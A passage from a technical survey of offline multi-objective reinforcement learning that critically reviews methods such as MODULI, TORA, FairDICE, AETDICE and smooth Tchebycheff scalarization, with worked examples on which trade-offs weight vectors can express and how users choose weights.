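On its own, MODULI's planner tends to respond to an unseen weight with the behaviour of the nearest seen one. A user who asks for slightly more speed than the log contains gets the fastest behaviour the planner learned, and raising the speed weight further has no effect. Yuan and colleagues add a second network, the sliding adapter or "slider", to continue the trend in behaviour beyond the range of the data.

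They first train the planner and freeze it. The slider then learns how the planner's noise prediction ε changes when the weight changes slightly. With w as the weight on the first component and Δ no larger than 0.001, its training target is

[ε(x, w + Δ) − ε(x, w − Δ)] / 2Δ

where x is the noisy plan. This is the slope of the prediction with respect to the weight. At runtime, the program finds the nearest weight w₀ in the training data and follows the slope from there:

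ε(x, w₀) + (w − w₀) × slider(x, w₀)

Suppose the training data for the hopper stops at a running weight of 0.52 and the user asks for 0.56. The program starts from the plan for 0.52 and adds 0.04 times the slider's output. In the published pseudocode, it spreads this shift over the ten denoising steps and also gradually moves the planner's weight input towards 0.56.

The slider extends the planner's behaviour along a tangent. This should work if more weight on running just means longer strides, but fail if the best behaviour beyond the edge of the training weights is a different gait, because the slider learns about the robot only from the planner. Adding the slider raised hypervolume and lowered return deviation in most of the nine tests on Narrow data.

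The table gives the return deviation on the expert data, with the slider included in MODULI:

| Task (unit) | Shattered, MORvS(P) | Shattered, MODULI | Narrow, MORvS(P) | Narrow, MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant (10³) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| MO-HalfCheetah (10³) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| MO-Hopper (10³) | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
| MO-Hopper-3obj (10³) | 1.60 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.38 |
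| MO-Swimmer (10²) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MO-Walker2d (10³) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.28 |

MODULI fills gaps in the training weights better than MORvS(P) on every task, including on the amateur data. It extrapolates less reliably. On the Narrow expert data for MO-Hopper, its deviation is 2.42, against 1.37 for MORvS(P), the plain feedforward network with no slider. MODULI's deviation is also higher on the Narrow data for the three-component hopper (expert and amateur) and MO-Ant (amateur). It has the higher hypervolume in all four cases, so choosing by hypervolume alone would favour the model that misses the requested trade-off by more.

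A hopper falls over easily, so a plan pushed slightly too far may end the run early and lose both rewards. That could explain the MO-Hopper result, but nobody seems to have tested it.

FP2 extrapolates without a slider. Over 36 comparisons on complete, Shattered and Narrow data, its median gain over MODULI is 1% in both hypervolume and alignment score, which is less than the variation between papers that test the same model. A more informative experiment in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy* measures the effect of missing data directly. It tests FP2 only on the weights missing from the Shattered expert data, then trains it for 1,000 more steps on good trajectories from those regions and tests it again. Hypervolume changes by less than 4% on every task and falls slightly on MO-Hopper, so the model had evidently filled the gaps well already. The alignment score on MO-Hopper rises only from 0.54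 to 0.60, so missing data is not the main reason for the low score on that task.

### Old logs with new reward components

D4MORL's behaviour policies were built to make different trade-offs. An organization's old log will more often come from a single controller that pursued one goal. To imitate this situation, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called MOSB from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from robots trained on a single reward. They kept the recorded states and actions and computed two new rewards for every step, one for speed and one for energy saving.

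They trained MORvS(P) on this data with weights estimated from each trajectory's returns, since no true weight labels exist. The table compares the hypervolumes, in tens of millions, of MORvS(P), the logged trajectories, and Lin and colleagues' value-based diffusion policy. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained robot, "replay" logs from its whole training history up to that point, and "expert mix" logs from both a half-trained and a fully trained robot.

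| Log | Trajectories in the log | MORvS(P) | Value-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1.32 | 1.17 | 3.56 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 1.21 | 1.71 | 3.25 |
| HalfCheetah, expert mix | 2.70 | 2.83 | 3.39 |
| Hopper, medium | 1.19 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| Hopper, replay | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| Hopper, expert mix | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Walker2d, replay | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
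| Walker2d, expert mix | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.46 |

On the medium log for HalfCheetah, the value-based policy reaches three times the hypervolume of MORvS(P). The sequence model beats the logged trajectories on five of the nine logs, usually by a small margin, but on two of the Hopper logs it reaches less than half their hypervolume. It comes closest to the value-based policy on the expert mixes, which contain two distinct kinds of behaviour.

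This is roughly what one should expect from imitation. If one controller produced the whole log, its trajectories all make similar trade-offs, so the estimated weights cluster together. The remaining differences between labels partly reflect luck and how skilled the robot was at the time. If a user then asks for a strong emphasis on energy saving, the log contains hardly any examples for the model to imitate. A value function, by contrast, can learn at individual steps that a gentler push would have saved energy, and combine such steps into a run that no trajectory in the log contains.

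Two features of the experiment favour the value-based policy. It again used 30 trial runs per weight vector, whereas MORvS(P) had none. Lin and colleagues also set the strength of the value-based policy's imitation penalty separately for each robot. For HalfCheetah, where the policy's lead is largest, the penalty was one fiftieth of that used for the other two robots, which left the policy much freer to depart from the log.

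Relabelling can add a new reward component to millions of recorded steps with little extra work, provided that the component can be calculated from the log. Energy use is easy to calculate because it depends on the recorded actions, but the noise a robot made is not if nobody recorded it. Relabelling cannot add behaviour that is missing from the log. Suppose a delivery company has logged only drivers in a hurry and now computes fuel use for each trip. A sequence model could learn which of the hurried trips used the least fuel, but it would have no example of a driver coasting up to a red light.

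### Weights chosen by trial

Li and colleagues also tested TORA on six navigation tasks in which a robot earns reward and incurs a safety cost that should stay below a limit. They tried a range of weight pairs, from almost all the weight on reward to almost all on safety, and for each task reported the pair that earned the most reward while staying within the limit. TORA stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while the constrained decision transformer exceeded it on five.

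These results show that some weight pair gives safe behaviour on each task, but not that a user could have chosen it beforehand. The constrained decision transformer had to meet a stated cost target, whereas TORA's results could come from the best of the settings tried. TORA's safe behaviour also came with low reward on some tasks. On one drone task, its normalized reward was 0.16, compared with 0.60 for a competing method that also stayed within the limit.

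### A test with intensive-care records

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, apply the approach to MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. One component rewards survival and the other rewards a short stay. They adapt MODT(P) to patient records of varying length and compare it with two weight-conditioned versions of conservative Q-learning and with three fixed policies trained for equal weights. They conclude that MODT(P) offers "superior flexibility" and lets clinicians adjust the trade-off without retraining.

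Nobody ran these policies on patients, so the scores are estimates from past records. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives more weight to recorded stays in which the clinicians acted as the new policy would have. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a value function to predict the new policy's return. The table compares the adapted transformer with the strongest fixed policy under each estimator, with the width of the WIS confidence interval in brackets. CQL is conservative Q-learning, and DDQN is another value-based method.

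| Weight on survival | WIS, transformer | WIS, fixed CQL | FQE, transformer | FQE, fixed DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 (0.149) | 0.883 (0.008) | 0.612 | 0.569 |
| 0.4 | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.883 (0.017) | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| 0.6 | 0.912 (0.269) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.572 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 (0.532) | 0.883 (0.012) | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1.0 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.529 | 0.574 |

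Under WIS, the fixed policy has the higher estimate at five of the eleven weights tested. Where the transformer's estimate is higher, the difference is at most 0.03. When survival has most of the weight, the intervals are far too wide for such a difference to matter. At a survival weight of 0.9, the transformer's estimate is 0.899 and its interval is 0.768 wide. For one of the weight-conditioned Q-learning methods, the interval is wider than the estimate at four weights.

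FQE has much narrower intervals, between 0.001 and 0.003, but these don't account for errors in the fitted value function. Its results are also nearly the opposite of those from WIS. The transformer's FQE estimate falls as the weight on survival increases, and the fixed DDQN policy does better at weights of 0.8 and above. With all the weight on survival, the transformer's score is the best of its eleven under WIS and the worst under FQE.

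The scores for the fixed policies also need caution. A fixed policy always earns the same two component returns, so its weighted return should change linearly as weight shifts from one component to the other. CQL's WIS estimate does not change, which is possible only if its two component returns are equal to three decimal places, but FQE estimates them at 0.502 and 0.590. A few recorded stays may be dominating the WIS estimate, a common weakness of the method. If so, CQL's narrow intervals don't show that the estimate is reliable.

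Bansal and Sharma report only weighted totals, and they take the transformer's high scores across the weights as evidence of flexibility. A policy that ignored the weights could also score highly at every weight if it did reasonably well on both components. To show that the weights change the treatment, the paper would need to estimate survival and length of stay separately at each weight and check that survival improves as its weight rises.

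## Which goals a weight vector can and cannot express

Even a model that follows its weights perfectly can serve only the goals that those weights describe. Because the weights sum to one, k component rewards leave only k − 1 weights free to vary. With two components, one weight is free, so the 501 weight vectors in Zhu and colleagues' tests all lie on a single line, and testing more would only sample that line more densely.

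Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't exclude any goals, since doubling a whole reward doesn't change which policy is best. The weights must also be non-negative, which does exclude some. MO-Ant's components reward movement along the x and y axes, so the weights can favour headings between the two, but walking backwards would require a negative weight.

A weight vector also can't express goals that aren't weighted combinations of the components. In MO-HalfCheetah, the speed reward stops rising at a forward speed of 4, so no weights make it worthwhile to run faster. A user also can't ask the robot to keep its body level, because neither component measures that. The robot might do so anyway if that saved energy, but the user couldn't control it.

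A further component widens the range only if it measures something new. Suppose a designer adds a third component that is simply the average of the speed return S and the energy return E. The weighted return becomes

w₁S + w₂E + w₃(S + E)/2 = (w₁ + w₃/2)S + (w₂ + w₃/2)E

The user now has three weights to set but still only one free choice, the balance between speed and energy saving.

### Outcomes that no weights select

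No weight vector can select some outcomes, even when the components measure everything the user cares about. Suppose a care robot divides its day between two patients, and each component measures the help that one patient receives. The robot has three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third has a lower total because the robot loses time moving between rooms. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

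If w is the weight on the first patient and 1 − w is the weight on the second, the weighted returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight vector makes (4, 4) the best.

On a graph, outcomes with the same weighted return lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best outcome is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides outwards. That point is always (10, 0) or (0, 10), because (4, 4) lies below the segment that joins them. If the third policy earned (6, 6) instead, it would lie above the segment and have the highest weighted return for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

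Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the general rule that weighted sums miss every solution on the non-convex parts of the front, where it bends inwards. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as an input, also reports that weighted sums approximate such fronts poorly.

This limitation matters to a user who thinks that the first hours of help are worth more than the last, or that neither patient should go without help, but not to one who values the two patients' help at a fixed exchange rate. At equal weights, the second user would rank (4, 4) last of the three.

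### Imitating an outcome that the weights cannot select

An offline sequence model can still produce (4, 4), because it imitates trajectories and does not search for the highest weighted return. D4MORL labels each trajectory with its return shares, so one that earned (4, 4) is labeled (0.5, 0.5). A user who asks for equal weights gets the balanced day if the log contains one. A model conditioned on vector returns can also produce (4, 4) when given it as the target. Pareto Conditioned Networks recovered the whole front in Deep Sea Treasure this way.

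So the return-share label makes more outcomes available, even though it misleads a user who reads the weights as rates of exchange. But the model can't improve on what it imitates. If the log contains only (10, 0) and (0, 10), the model has no example to follow when a user requests equal weights. D4MORL is a weak test of whether the model can reach the additional outcomes, because its behaviour policies were trained on weighted objectives, and such training tends to avoid dents.

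Methods that use the weights to maximise a weighted return don't have this advantage. TORA, which adds the predictions of separate planners, is a partial exception because it also stays close to the log. If the log contains the three outcomes equally often and the penalty β for departing from it is 1, TORA's ideal distribution at equal weights gives (4, 4) a probability of 16%. A larger β raises this towards one third, the outcome's share of the log, but never above it.

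### Mixing policies

Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and spends the day with one patient or the other. Over many days the average return is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) for both patients. Randomising this way can produce any average on the line segment between two policies' returns, so the set of achievable averages has no dents. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for policies that obey safety constraints, whose average returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

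If only averages matter, every outcome on the front is optimal for some weight vector, but other outcomes may be optimal for the same weights. At equal weights, the coin toss has a weighted return of 5, and so do (10, 0), (0, 10) and every other mixture of the two. At a weight of 0.51 on the first patient, the best policy yields (10, 0), which leaves the second patient with nothing.

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions that earn (1, 4) and (3, 1). The goal is the mixture with the highest product of average returns, which takes the first action 58% of the time and averages (1.83, 2.75). The weights that make this mixture optimal are (0.6, 0.4), but they give both actions a weighted return of 2.2, so every other mixture is optimal too.

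A penalty for departing from the log breaks such ties. Kim and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, some weight vector leads to exactly the policy that maximises their fairness objective under the same penalty. If the first action appears in 70% of the log, that policy takes it 66% of the time. The user would still have to find the right weights. They could train policies for many weight vectors and compare them, but this soon becomes impractical as components are added.

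### Average returns and single runs

The coin toss is fair on average, but on any given day one patient gets no help. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user wants to be balanced. Let u be a utility function, which turns a vector return into a number that measures how good it is. There are two ways to apply it:

- utility of average returns: u(E[R])
- average utility of each run: E[u(R)]

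The average utility over runs, E[u(R)], equals the utility of the average returns, u(E[R]), when u is a weighted sum. For other functions, the two can favour different policies. *AETDICE* shows this with three actions that earn (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), using the utility log R₁ + log R₂, which rises steeply when a low return improves.

| Policy | Average returns | Utility of average returns | Average utility of each run |
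|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Half (9, 1), half (1, 9) | (5, 5) | 3.22 | 2.20 |

A user who cares about long-run averages should choose the mixture, which makes sense when a policy runs many times for the same people. When somebody faces a decision only once, such as a course of treatment, it makes more sense to care about each run and choose (4, 4).

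*AETDICE* also tests both criteria on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, one passenger at a time, in 50-step shifts. The taxi trained on average utility served both groups in every shift. The taxi trained on the utility of averages served only one group per shift and balanced the groups only across shifts. Each taxi did much worse than the other on the criterion it wasn't trained on. For example, average utility per run was 1.20 for the first taxi and 0.11 for the second.

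Judging each run separately also makes the best action depend on the rewards already earned. Suppose the agent has earned (2, 0) before choosing among the three actions. The final returns would be (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), whose products are 11, 24 and 27. The third action is now the best, although the state and the actions are the same. A policy that takes only the current state as input can't make this adjustment.

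### Fairness functions

FairDICE replaces the weighted sum with a sum of utilities of the average returns:

u(J₁) + … + u(Jₙ)

where Jᵢ is the policy's average return on component i. Kim and colleagues use a family of functions called α-fairness:

u(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x when α = 1

At α = 0, the objective is the plain sum. At α = 1, it is Nash social welfare, the sum of logarithms in the table above. As α grows, it approaches max–min fairness, which depends only on the worst-off component. The better of the single policies (9, 1) and (4, 4) changes from the first to the second as α rises past 0.5, where both score 8.

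FairDICE needs no weight labels because it learns the weights during training, which adds one learned number per component. For Nash social welfare without the imitation penalty, the weight on a component at the optimum is 1/Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is that component's return, so components with lower returns get more weight. The algorithm estimates the value of each state under these weights and uses it to estimate how often a better policy would take each logged action. It then imitates the logged actions in those proportions.

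In a small maze with three goals, Kim and colleagues trained on 300 trajectories from a random policy. They measured balance with Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal. The policy trained for Nash welfare scored 0.996, compared with 0.500 for a policy trained on the plain sum. Its total return was only about 5% lower.

The D4MORL results are different, because Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026, *[Re] FairDICE*) found an error in the published code for continuous actions. The code multiplied every weight by every action's log-probability and summed the results, when it should have multiplied each weight only by its own action's log-probability. This gave every logged action the same influence, so the program was doing ordinary imitation. The original team confirmed the error.

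Yet the faulty version had seemed competitive with weight-conditioned models on Nash welfare. Adema and colleagues suggest that D4MORL's behaviour policies for most intermediate weights act so similarly that imitating the whole log gives a decent compromise. If so, D4MORL is a poor test of whether a fairness objective works. Their corrected version clearly beat plain imitation on the MO-HalfCheetah expert data but roughly matched it on most other datasets. It was also very sensitive to the strength of the imitation penalty, and most settings did worse than plain imitation. A strictly offline user has no easy way to find a good setting.

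The method did better in the small discrete tasks, where the error didn't apply. Even there, it only partly made up for a log in which 80% of the visits went to one goal.

### Transforming each run before averaging

AETDICE covers both criteria with one formula:

G(E[F(R)])

F transforms the returns of each run, E averages the results over runs, and G combines the averages into one number. If F leaves the returns unchanged, the result is the ordinary weighted return when G is a weighted sum, and FairDICE's objective when G is a sum of concave utilities. If F is non-linear and G is linear, the result is the utility of each run, averaged over runs.

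Offline training needs a reward for every step, but F applies to a whole run. AETDICE therefore pays each step the amount by which it raises F:

new reward = F(rewards so far + this step's reward) − F(rewards so far)

Suppose F is the square root. A step that earns 7 after the run has earned 9 is worth √16 − √9 = 1, while the same step at the start is worth √7, or about 2.65. When these values are summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave F of the total return. The policy receives the rewards earned so far and the time step as extra inputs, so it can shift toward a component that has earned too little. The log therefore has to cover different reward histories as well as different states.

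On MO-Ant, a weighted objective with equal weights makes the robot walk diagonally. With an exponential F, which favours doing one thing very well, it walked along only one axis. When the experimenters added a logarithmic G, it walked along one axis in 67% of runs and the other in 33%. Such a split would be hard to specify with a weighted sum.

F can also be a ratio, such as distance travelled per unit of energy, which no fixed weights can express. On MO-Walker2d, a version of this ratio that emphasized energy most often made the robot collapse, since a short run uses little energy. Non-linear goals can therefore fail in the same way as a badly written single reward, though adding a second utility for staying upright prevented the collapse in this case.

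### Measuring shortfalls from an ideal point

Tchebycheff scalarization keeps the weight vector but changes the formula. It starts from an ideal point z, which is at least as good as the best return on every component, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ)

For the care robot, let z be (10, 10). With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall from z is 5 for (10, 0) and (0, 10), but 3 for the balanced day, (4, 4). The balanced day minimizes this shortfall for any weight on the first patient between 0.375 and 0.625.

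Besides rates of exchange and return shares, the weights can now express how far each component falls short of its ideal relative to the others. Where the front is continuous, the best outcome usually makes all the weighted shortfalls equal, so a component with twice the weight of another falls half as far short.

If the robot may randomise and only averages count, this rule also gives finer control than a weighted sum. At weights of (0.6, 0.4), it selects the mixture that averages (6, 4), while a weighted sum would select (10, 0). Under these conditions it never selects (4, 4), because the coin toss is better for both patients on average. To get a balanced result every day, the rule has to apply to each run instead of to the averages.

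The maximum has sharp corners, which slow down gradient-based training. Lin, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

μ log(exp(w₁(z₁ − R₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₙ(zₙ − Rₙ)/μ))

They prove that, under mild conditions, every outcome on the front is optimal for some weights if μ is small enough. As μ grows, the formula behaves more like a weighted sum, as *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes. Lower scores are better. At equal weights and μ = 1, the balanced day (4, 4) scores 3.7 and (10, 0) scores 5.0, so the balanced day is preferred. At μ = 10 the scores are 9.9 and 9.7, so (10, 0) is preferred.

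Lin, Zhang and colleagues also trained single models that take the weights as input, on six synthetic test problems and five engineering design problems. The smooth formula came closest to the true hypervolume on ten of the eleven. For a rocket injector with three objectives, its gap was 0.011, compared with 0.142 for weighted sums. These problems involve no sequence of actions and no randomness. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and gives conditions under which the smooth formula finds all Pareto-optimal policies.

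In practice, nobody knows the ideal point beforehand. *GraphAllocBench* found the smooth version the most robust option on strongly dented fronts, but had to estimate the ideal point during training and keep updating it. An offline program could estimate it from the best returns in the log. A sequence model could then use the weights in this sense by labelling each trajectory with weights proportional to 1/(zᵢ − Rᵢ), which gives (4, 4) the label (0.5, 0.5).

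### Cost limits

Users often think in terms of limits: drive as fast as possible, but keep the risk below a certain level. The constrained decision transformer, with its separate targets for reward and cost, takes this form of request. Suppose three driving policies earn the following:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 18 |
| Fast | 20 | 40 |

With a cost limit of 20, the moderate policy is the best of the three. A weighted objective subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ depends on the weights. The moderate policy beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.15 and beats the fast one only if λ is above 0.64, so no weights select it.

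Mixing raises the same problem as before. If the car drives fast on three days out of seven and cautiously on the other four, its average cost is exactly 20 and its average reward is 10.9, well above the moderate policy's 6. But the cost on each fast day is twice the limit. A user who sets a limit therefore has to say whether it applies to the average or to every run.

Even where suitable weights exist, a cost limit is often easier to set because it is in the same units as the cost. To find λ, a user would have to know how much reward each additional unit of cost brings, which is why Li and colleagues chose TORA's weights on the safety tasks by trial and error.

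A sequence model may treat a requested cost as a target to match rather than a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training by imitation teaches the model to match both the reward and cost targets, although the user wants as much reward as possible and would be happy with a lower cost. A request for a cost of 20 may produce a cost near 20 even when a safer run would earn as much. The paper weights and regularises the training so that the model favours trajectories with better combinations of reward and cost. *CORMA* (2026) extends this kind of model to several constraints, so a user can set a separate limit for each type of harm.

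### What a user can still change after training

The more expressive objectives often leave the user less to adjust:

| Method | The user can change | Training fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based policy with weights | weights | components, weighted-sum formula |
| Sequence model with return-share labels | weights, and the return target if it has one | components, meaning of the labels |
| FairDICE | nothing | components, fairness function |
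| AETDICE | nothing | components, F and G |
| Smooth Tchebycheff model with weight input | weights | components, ideal point, μ |
| Constrained decision transformer | reward target, cost limit | which signals count as reward and cost |

FairDICE and AETDICE each produce one policy for one objective. A hospital that wanted to move from Nash welfare to max–min fairness would have to train a new policy. In principle, a network could take α as an input, as others take weights, but training would have to cover a range of α values.

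### Adding a component later

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot decides after training that noise matters too. If a program can calculate noise from the log, it can add a third return to every trajectory. A joint model such as MORvS(P) then needs a longer weight vector and retraining on the whole dataset.

With return-share labels, the old weights change as well. A trajectory with returns of 600 and 1,400 has the label (0.3, 0.7). Adding a quietness return of 2,000 changes the label to (0.15, 0.35, 0.5). The new share depends on the units of the quietness reward, so someone has to choose those units carefully.

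TORA needs only one more planner, trained on comparisons of how quiet the logged segments were, and the others stay as they are. Each denoising step then takes more computation because it runs three planners instead of two. Small errors in the separate planners may also add up, and the published tests all use two objectives, so they provide little evidence of how well larger sets combine.

Either way, the new component adds one degree of freedom to the goals that can be expressed. Neither approach can produce quiet behaviour that the log doesn't contain.

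### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Another line of research tries to avoid fixing the components before training. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train on logged transitions without any rewards. They learn two functions, F and B (this F is unrelated to the one in AETDICE), each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The product

F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

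estimates how much the agent will visit state s′ in future if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy with setting z. The estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the log, and later visits count for less.

At runtime, the user supplies a reward r(s) for the logged states, and the program computes

z = average over logged states of r(s) × B(s)

The agent then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, which estimates the future reward under r. It needs no further training. If the log records the angle of a robot's body, a user can write a reward for keeping the body level, even though nobody thought of that goal during training.

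The setting z acts as a weight vector over d learned features instead of k chosen components, and d is usually in the dozens or more. The span argument still applies. Two rewards that lead to the same z get the same policy, so distinctions that the features don't capture are lost. The reward must also depend on something the state records. A user could ask the care robot for (4, 4) by adding a reward for days on which both patients get help, but only if the state records who has had a visit.

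*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested the method offline on a range of simulated tasks. With a good dataset, the method reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on each task's reward. That is a moderate loss in performance for a much wider choice of goals, but the user has to write a reward function instead of setting a few weights.

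## How people choose the weights when the system is in use

Someone has to choose the weights before a weight-conditioned model can act. The user can state them as numbers, pick an outcome from a display, or compare or demonstrate behaviour while a program infers the weights. To state numbers, the user must know how much of one component is worth giving up for more of another. Picking from a display only requires recognising a good outcome, but a program must first predict what each option will deliver. Comparisons and demonstrations don't require the user to state numbers either, but the program must infer why the user preferred one behaviour, and the inference may be wrong.

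### Stating numbers in advance

Suppose a robot has three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (5, 5.2) and (0, 10). The table shows their weighted returns for three weights on the first component:

| Weight on the first component | (10, 0) | (5, 5.2) | (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 4.80 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.00 |
| 0.52 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 4.80 |

The middle policy is best only when this weight lies between about 0.49 and 0.51. A user who means 0.50 but enters 0.52 gets none of the second component.

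How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If the weighted return at 0.50 describes it exactly, the mistake costs only 2%, because (10, 0) is worth 5.0 instead of 5.1. Small errors are always cheap in this sense. Let R be the best outcome for the true weights w, and R′ the best for the entered weights w′. Since R′ is at least as good as R under w′,

w · R − w · R′ ≤ (w − w′) · (R − R′)

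and the right-hand side shrinks with the error in the weights. But many people would enter 0.50 because they want some of both components, and for them (10, 0) is a complete failure.

A model trained on return-share labels would be less sensitive to the chosen weight here. The middle policy's share is 0.49, so it is the closest match for any weight between about 0.25 and 0.75. The user can't tell from a slider which kind of model it controls.

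A change of units can have the same effect as a wrong entry. If a software update records the first component in units half as large, the returns become (20, 0), (10, 5.2) and (0, 10). At equal weights, a policy that maximises the weighted return now chooses the first option, which has a weighted return of 10, against 7.6 for the middle one. Scaling every component to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but then how much one component counts against another depends on the best and worst returns in the log.

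Even specialists find it hard to set weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and tried to find weights that ranked the pairs the same way. All 11 could see the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw an alignment score, which (ignoring ties) is the number of pairs ranked as the expert ranked them, minus the number ranked the other way, divided by the total. For example, weights that match the expert on 12 of the 15 pairs score 0.6.

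Muslimani and colleagues then trained new policies with each participant's final weights. The policies landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The effect on effort is clearer. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. A similar score could help with an offline model, since computing the score requires only the recorded returns of a few logged trajectories and someone's opinion of which are better.

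TORA trains without weight labels because, as Li and colleagues argue, people rarely know their exact weights. At runtime, the user must still give a number for every component. Someone who can't say what weights lay behind a past drive is unlikely to find it easier to state them for the next one, but at runtime they can watch the result and try again.

### Finding weights by trial

In TORA's safety experiment, Li and colleagues chose the weights this way, keeping the best of the pairs that met the cost limit. They present this as simpler than constrained training, which has to adjust a penalty as it learns. The training is simpler, but someone has to test each pair to measure its cost, including pairs that turn out to be dangerous. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but with a real drone the search could cause the crashes that the limit is meant to prevent.

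Some of the chosen pairs leave little room for error. Costs are scaled so that the limit is 1. In one rolling-ball task, the chosen pair had an average cost of 0.92, with a spread of 0.22 between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. If the same runs were used to choose the pair and to score it, the reported cost is probably also a little too low, because the rule favours pairs that happened to do well in those runs.

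On a drone task, the chosen weights of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on safety gave a reward of 0.27 and a cost of zero, leaving the whole cost allowance unused. A finer search might have found weights that gave more reward, or the behaviour may jump from very cautious to unsafe, as it does between the three policies above.

A simulator also has to be accurate enough for the weights to carry over to the real system. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot character in simulation to imitate recorded movements, with random weights on seven rewards. An operator can then adjust the weights while watching the robot, without retraining. They note that rewards for smooth movement typically need much more weight on a real robot than in simulation. Weights chosen in simulation may therefore be wrong for the real robot, so the final tuning has to happen on the hardware.

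### Choosing from displayed outcomes

With a display, the user of the three-policy robot would see all three pairs of returns and pick (5, 5.2). The program could then set the weight to 0.50 itself, so the user would not risk missing the narrow range. If no weights select the outcome the user picks, the program could pass its returns to a model that accepts return targets.

People need some guidance when choosing from a large set of options. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure in which the user sets a target and a strict limit for each objective. In radiotherapy, a clinician might aim to cover more than 95% of a tumour and never accept less than 90%. The program shows a few treatment plans, and the clinician moves one target or limit. The program then uses that change to update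 its estimate of the clinician's weights and shows new plans. It also searches just beyond the stated limits for better plans that the clinician might have missed.

Chen and colleagues tested this by having an expert plan treatment for three past cervical cancer patients, with six objectives to balance and 30 minutes per case. They divided the result on each objective by the result from the hospital's approved plan, then averaged these ratios. The procedure scored 1.11, compared with 0.80 when the expert could only say which of two plans was better. In one case the expert found a plan with slightly better tumour coverage and a lower bladder dose than the approved plan. One expert and three cases are too few to predict how other clinicians would do.

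In a separate study, 21 online workers chose magazine cover images by trading off realism against vivid colour. They rated the procedure more expressive than pairwise comparison (4.25 against 3.20 out of 5) but also more mentally demanding (3.75 against 2.75).

An offline sequence model can't calculate the outcome of each weight vector in advance, the way a planning program calculates the radiation dose before treatment. The display would have to rely on trial runs, a simulator or estimates from old records, and the estimates from old records disagreed badly in the intensive-care test. It could instead show logged trajectories, whose outcomes are real, but the best of those outcomes may have been due to luck.

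*LEMUR* also leaves the final choice to the user, who picks from a small set of trained policies. In its test with human feedback, two of the paper's authors each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. Those comparisons trained the component rewards, so the test doesn't show how well people choose between the finished policies.

### Inferring weights from comparisons

When a person compares two trajectories A and B, a program can treat the answer as evidence about the weights. The usual model gives the probability of choosing A as

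1 / (1 + exp(−w · (R_A − R_B)))

so the person usually picks the higher weighted return but sometimes slips. The program looks for the weights that make all the answers most likely.

Asking people to compare pairs of outcomes can narrow down their weights in very few questions. A person who reliably prefers (5, 5.2) to (10, 0) must have a first weight below 0.51, and one who also prefers it to (0, 10) must have a first weight above 0.49. Few people could have stated this range directly.

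The method fails when a weighted sum can't represent the person's preferences. Suppose the person prefers the care robot's balanced day, (4, 4), to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first preference requires a weight below 0.4 on the first component, and the second requires a weight above 0.6. The program allows for errors in the answers and estimates a weight of 0.5. A policy that maximises the weighted return then picks one of the two options the person rejected.

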